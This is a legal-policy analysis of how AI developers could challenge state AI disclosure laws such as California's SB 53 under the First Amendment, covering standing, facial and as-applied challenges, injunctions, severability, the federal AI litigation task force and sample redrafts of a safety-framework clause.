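Suppose California sues a large developer for releasing a model without publishing a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment. The assessment found that the model could break into a network like the one AISI built. California reads SB 53 to require the developer to publish both that finding and its overall conclusion about how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe. The developer objects to publishing either, and the state offers all the evidence above.

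Under *Zauderer*, California would need to show that the harm is more than hypothetical and that the disclosure is reasonably related to preventing it. The AISI results and the real incidents are enough to show this. The burden on the developer is modest because it has already written the assessment and can redact its secrets. The state should win on the test result, which is a fact about the company's own product. The assessment's overall conclusion probably falls outside *Zauderer*. METR and Anthropic looked at the same private data and disagreed on whether a warning threshold had been crossed, which suggests such conclusions are not "purely factual and uncontroversial".

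*Central Hudson* would require California to prove that publication directly advances safety. In the climate case, the state had studies that found lower emissions where governments required reports. No comparable study exists for AI risk summaries. California could point to the flaws METR found in Anthropic's earlier report. It could also point out that Anthropic announced on November 10, five days after METR published its reviews, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But the company attributed that decision to what it expected of future models, so the timing alone is weak evidence that publishing the reviews prompted it.

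The state would have a better argument that disclosure helps customers. A hospital or power company would clearly find an attack test's result useful when deciding whether to give an agent access to its network. California should therefore win on disclosure of the test result, though its case would be weaker than under *Zauderer*. Disclosure of the overall conclusion would be a close question, because a forecast that experts dispute is less useful to customers. A confidential alternative would not defeat the requirement, since the state needs only a reasonable fit.

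Under strict scrutiny, California would probably lose on both. It could prove a compelling interest in preventing computer attacks, and perhaps in preventing biological ones. But it would also have to prove that publication is necessary, and the Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports and internal-risk summaries in confidence under the state's statute. The developer would propose sending the office the whole assessment, unredacted, instead of publishing it. California has strong evidence that the model is dangerous, but so far it has very little evidence that publishing the assessment would prevent more harm than giving it to that office.

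## Bringing a challenge and drafting a law to survive one

A developer with a good free-speech argument can still lose because it sued too late, challenged too much of the law, or tried to assert someone else's rights. These limits on lawsuits also matter to legislators, because how they divide and word a statute affects which suits a court will hear.

### Who can sue

A company doesn't have to break a law and wait for a fine before challenging it. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group wanted to accuse a congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, but Ohio law made it a crime to lie about candidates. The Supreme Court let the group sue because it planned to say things the law arguably prohibited and faced a credible threat of enforcement.

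A developer facing a $1 million penalty for not publishing a safety framework can easily meet that test. Judge Bernal accepted that xAI could challenge AB 2013, partly because California's attorney general had not disavowed enforcement. A state can also narrow a dispute by disavowing enforcement. If California announced that SB 53 does not require an overall forecast of catastrophe, a developer would struggle to show it risked a penalty for leaving one out. The public would then lose the forecast without a court ruling on it.

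Trade groups can sue for their members only if the court does not need details about each company. When NetChoice challenged California's law on personalized feeds for minors, the Ninth Circuit held that it could not bring as-applied claims for its members because a judge would have to examine each company's algorithm, according to an August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Meta and YouTube then sued in their own names, alongside TikTok, which is not a member. AI developers' safety frameworks also differ, so a developer that objects to what a law makes it write would probably have to sue in its own name and submit its own documents as evidence.

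### Attacking a whole law or one application

A company can bring a facial challenge, which argues that a law is invalid across its applications, or an as-applied challenge, which asks only for protection in the company's own situation. Justice Kagan wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) that the Court has made facial challenges "hard to win". To rule on one, a judge must work out everything the law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the constitutional ones. The challenger wins only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial by comparison.

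A facial challenge to SB 53's entire reporting clause would therefore be a mistake, because the clause covers release dates and contact details, which California can plainly require. A developer would do better to challenge a single requirement. *Moody* leaves room for that, since Kagan considered the duty to explain removed posts separately from the limits on removing them.

Some publication duties also burden every company in the same way. In the 2021 case about charities' donors, the Supreme Court struck down California's rule for all charities because the state's failure to tailor it was the same in every case. The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning in 2024 to the risk assessments on harm to children, since every covered business had to give the same kind of opinion. A rule requiring every large developer to justify changes to its framework could be struck down on its face for that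 reason. A duty to report results under the developer's own framework is better protected, because it might require an opinion from one company and only test scores from another.

States are already using *Moody* against AI developers. In xAI's suit over Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has substantial constitutional applications.

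An as-applied claim is easier to win but helps fewer people. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. Even a judge who thinks a law is invalid for everyone may therefore protect only the company that sued. Its competitors would have to rely on the decision's reasoning or file their own cases.

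### Getting an injunction in time

To block a law while its case proceeds, a company must show that it will probably win and that, without an injunction, it will suffer harm a later judgment could not repair. It must also show that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an injunction, two factors that courts treat as one when the government is the defendant. In the Ninth Circuit, a company bringing a free-speech challenge need only make a colourable claim that the law infringes its rights, and the government must then justify the law.

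Companies often assume that a speech claim by itself establishes irreparable harm, because a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. That assumption is risky, as xAI found in Minnesota after waiting almost three months to sue. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes Judge Donovan Frank's conclusion that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found that the balance of harms favoured the state.

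xAI then did better on appeal. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit blocked the law while it considers the case, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Nobody can tell from it whether the judges expected the speech claim to succeed or simply disagreed with Frank about the delay.

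A company that challenges the Illinois frontier law may not get similar treatment. Governor Pritzker signed the law on July 6, so a developer that sued in mid-December over the duties beginning on January 1 would have waited more than five months. The framework and audit duties begin in 2028, so there is more time to contest them.

### Striking one clause and keeping the rest

When a federal court finds part of a state law invalid, that state's own rules determine whether the rest stays in force. California courts ask whether they can remove the invalid words without making the text ungrammatical, whether the remainder still works, and whether the legislature would have enacted it alone. A severability clause mostly helps with the last question.

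A single sentence in SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish its framework. A judge could cross out the words about publishing and leave a workable duty to write a framework and follow it. Striking the definition of catastrophic risk would do far more damage, because many other duties depend on it.

In 2024, for example, Judge Edward Davila blocked only part of California's law on children's feeds. He blocked the limits on sending children notifications at certain hours and the duty to publish yearly figures about young users, but left the rules on personalized feeds in force.

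### Plaintiffs outside the large developers

A rich company that objects to publishing a safety report is not an appealing plaintiff. In June 2026, while federal export controls were keeping Anthropic's Fable model off the market, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, urged opponents of such controls to look for other plaintiffs. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes him asking which facts would best show that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who "outside the labs" could sue.

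Consumers used this tactic successfully in the 1976 case about Virginia's drug-price advertising, suing because they wanted to hear the prices. A researcher who lost access to Fable halfway through a project could make a similar claim. She would need a close connection to the developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that wanting to hear what others might say online is not enough to sue. Users may also have to bring their own cases. MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026) reports that Minnesota asked the court to dismiss xAI's suit, arguing in part that the company could not assert its users' rights.

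The tactic is much less useful against disclosure duties, since those duties don't require users to write anything. AB 2013 may be an exception, because it also covers hobbyists who give models away, and their descriptions are harder to call commercial speech. Legislators could avoid the problem by exempting free models, but the public would then learn less about them, and some are widely used.

Ball expected people in AI safety to object that a successful First Amendment challenge would make all regulation impossible, including the lighter kind he favours. He replied that the First Amendment would impose real limits, but that he would regulate the companies rather than their models. That approach works for security rules but works badly for publication duties, because there the company is the speaker. Thezvi doubts that courts would protect every use of a model, and predicts that if they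 did, the government would restrict training or access instead. That seems likely, and such restrictions would leave users worse off than a narrow rule about dangerous uses.

### The federal government as an opponent

The Justice Department may also challenge state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely for that purpose. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, including any that may make developers "disclose or report" information in a way that violates the First Amendment. That wording covers confidential incident reports as well as public documents, but Trump did not name any disclosure law he considered unconstitutional.

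The order does not itself invalidate any law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that before a law is blocked, Commerce has to refer it, the Justice Department has to sue, and a judge has to grant an injunction. The threat to funding is more immediate, because states on the list could lose some federal broadband money before any court rules.

Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A bipartisan House bill described by Sokhansanj and Arnold would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. If California violates the First Amendment by compelling a developer to describe its model, a federal agency would need a good explanation of why its own requirement is different.

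The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026. In the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), she named interstate commerce and federal preemption as possible grounds for suits, along with any other reason a law might be unlawful. The department's public record since then is short and includes nothing on compelled disclosure. In April it joined xAI's case against Colorado, but on equal-protection grounds. The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether that case was part of the work begun under the order.

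On August 18 the department filed a statement in xAI's Minnesota case. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law reaches much further than federal law. The state law might cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, for example. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed the statement. The associate attorney general is the task force's vice chair, but the article does not describe the filing as the task force's work. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department created a separate group in November to prosecute misuse of AI.

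The department may have relied on equal protection in Colorado because a 1964 statute lets the attorney general join private suits over race or sex discrimination. No similar general statute covers free speech, and the right not to speak belongs to the developer. In a challenge to SB 53, the department would therefore be more useful supporting a company's lawsuit than bringing its own. So far the order has not deterred legislatures much. Six months after Trump signed it, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

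### What a drafter can choose

Severability can save the rest of a law when a court strikes down one clause, but the ruling still sets a precedent. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can produce a ruling that makes better ones harder to defend. Their main advice is to require facts rather than judgements. *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), a presentation to Kentucky legislators that is much more sceptical of AI regulation, similarly warns that courts often reject disclosure requirements that are subjective, editorial or too burdensome.

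A law that requires only facts can still be blocked. The yearly figures that Davila blocked were only numbers, but he did not see how publishing them would protect children. A drafter should be able to explain how someone will use each required fact. Leaving out judgements also deprives the public of what engineers have learned from months of working with a model, which may give a better sense of its dangers than any score.

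If a law lets developers report results in their own terms, it avoids the worst feature of California's content-moderation law, which made companies sort speech into the state's categories. But companies can then choose definitions that make them look good, and readers can't compare one firm's "high" risk with another's. Legislators could prescribe neutral headings, such as the name of the test, the number of attempts, the score and a comparison with human performance, and let each company define its own thresholds. This would fail if a heading named a contested subject, such as political bias.

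Confidential filing reduces the burden on speech and gives the agency more detail than a company would publish. But a duty to give opinions about lawful content can fail in court even if the filing is confidential, as the ruling on children's risk assessments shows. Confidentiality also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the agency ignored a warning. A state could have companies file the full assessment and publish only the completed test results. Or the agency could publish the results itself, as Oregon's agency does with drug prices, so the company would not have to address the public on its own website.

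Letting a company redact its disclosures removes much of the trade-secret objection that California faces over AB 2013, but it also lets the company decide what to hide. The agency could receive an unredacted copy and ask a judge to restore material the company had no good reason to remove. That would be slow, and the company might have replaced the model by the time the judge ruled.

A law's stated purpose affects which test a court applies. If the purpose is to inform customers, the state has a better claim that the disclosure is commercial speech. Safety is a weightier interest, but a safety report may have little to do with a sale. Legislators should therefore state the purpose that fits each duty instead of listing every possible benefit. For example, a power company can use the results of a hacking test when choosing a model, so a state could defend the disclosure of those results as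 a way to inform customers. No customer buys a system that the developer uses only internally, and a state would do better to defend reports on internal use as confidential safety filings.

Legislative findings help little unless they describe specific dangers and explain why less restrictive measures would not work. xAI's lawyer told the Minnesota court that legislators had not weighed the free-speech problems with their ban. He suggested focusing on consent and distribution, and protecting companies that act in good faith. If legislators had considered those ideas and recorded their reasons for rejecting them, the state could have cited those reasons in response. Challengers can also quote careless remarks in the legislative record, as xAI did with the Senate analysis about bias, although Judge Bernal rejected its argument. Even when the findings are detailed, a judge applying strict scrutiny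 will examine the evidence independently.

Putting each duty in its own clause makes it easier for a court to sever an invalid duty and keep the rest, without harming the public. Some drafters might also add a fallback that turns a blocked duty to publish into a duty to file confidentially. The fallback would preserve some oversight, but a challenger would cite it as the legislature's own admission that a less restrictive alternative exists.

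### Redrafting one clause

The duty to justify changes to a safety framework is among the weakest parts of the frontier laws. In simplified form, it reads:

> A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new framework within 30 days, with a justification for the change.

Suppose a developer drops its promise to have outsiders test each model for help with biological weapons, because two competitors have dropped theirs. Under this clause it has to defend that decision in public. A first redraft replaces the defence with facts:

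> A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish, within 30 days, the new framework, the date of the change, and a list of each test, threshold and safeguard it has added, altered or removed.

The developer now has to state that it removed the outside test, and when. Anyone can check the list against the old framework, and a customer who cared about the test can ask what happened. The state can argue that the developer is only describing existing policy, which the Ninth Circuit in *X Corp.* distinguished from explaining the reasons for it. But neither the public nor the state learns why the developer made the change. The duties are also still in one sentence, which makes it harder for a court to strike one without affecting the others.

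A second redraft separates the duties and recovers the reasons for the regulator:

> (a) Within 30 days of a material change to its safety framework, a large developer must publish the new framework.
>
> (b) By the same deadline, it must publish the date of the change and a list of each test, threshold and safeguard it has added, altered or removed.
>
> (c) By the same deadline, it must send the Office any existing record in which the people who approved the change gave their reasons. It need not create a record, and it may ask a court to review this demand before complying. The Office must keep the record confidential.
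>
> (d) If a court blocks one of these duties, the others remain in force.

Clause (c) requires existing documents rather than a new statement, unlike the children's risk assessments, which businesses had to write for the state. In the example, the Office would receive the minutes of the meeting at which executives discussed their competitors. The chance to go to court before complying answers the Fourth Amendment objection that succeeded in *Patel*. If a judge struck down even the list in (b), the state would still have the new framework and the minutes.

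The second redraft is the safest of the three versions in court, but it is easy to evade. A developer could stop recording its reasons, or have its lawyers write them and claim legal privilege. Customers and journalists would see no explanation unless the company chose to give one. The Office could publish an anonymized yearly summary of why companies changed their frameworks. But with so few large developers, readers could often guess which company gave which reason, and a developer could then argue that its records were not really confidential.
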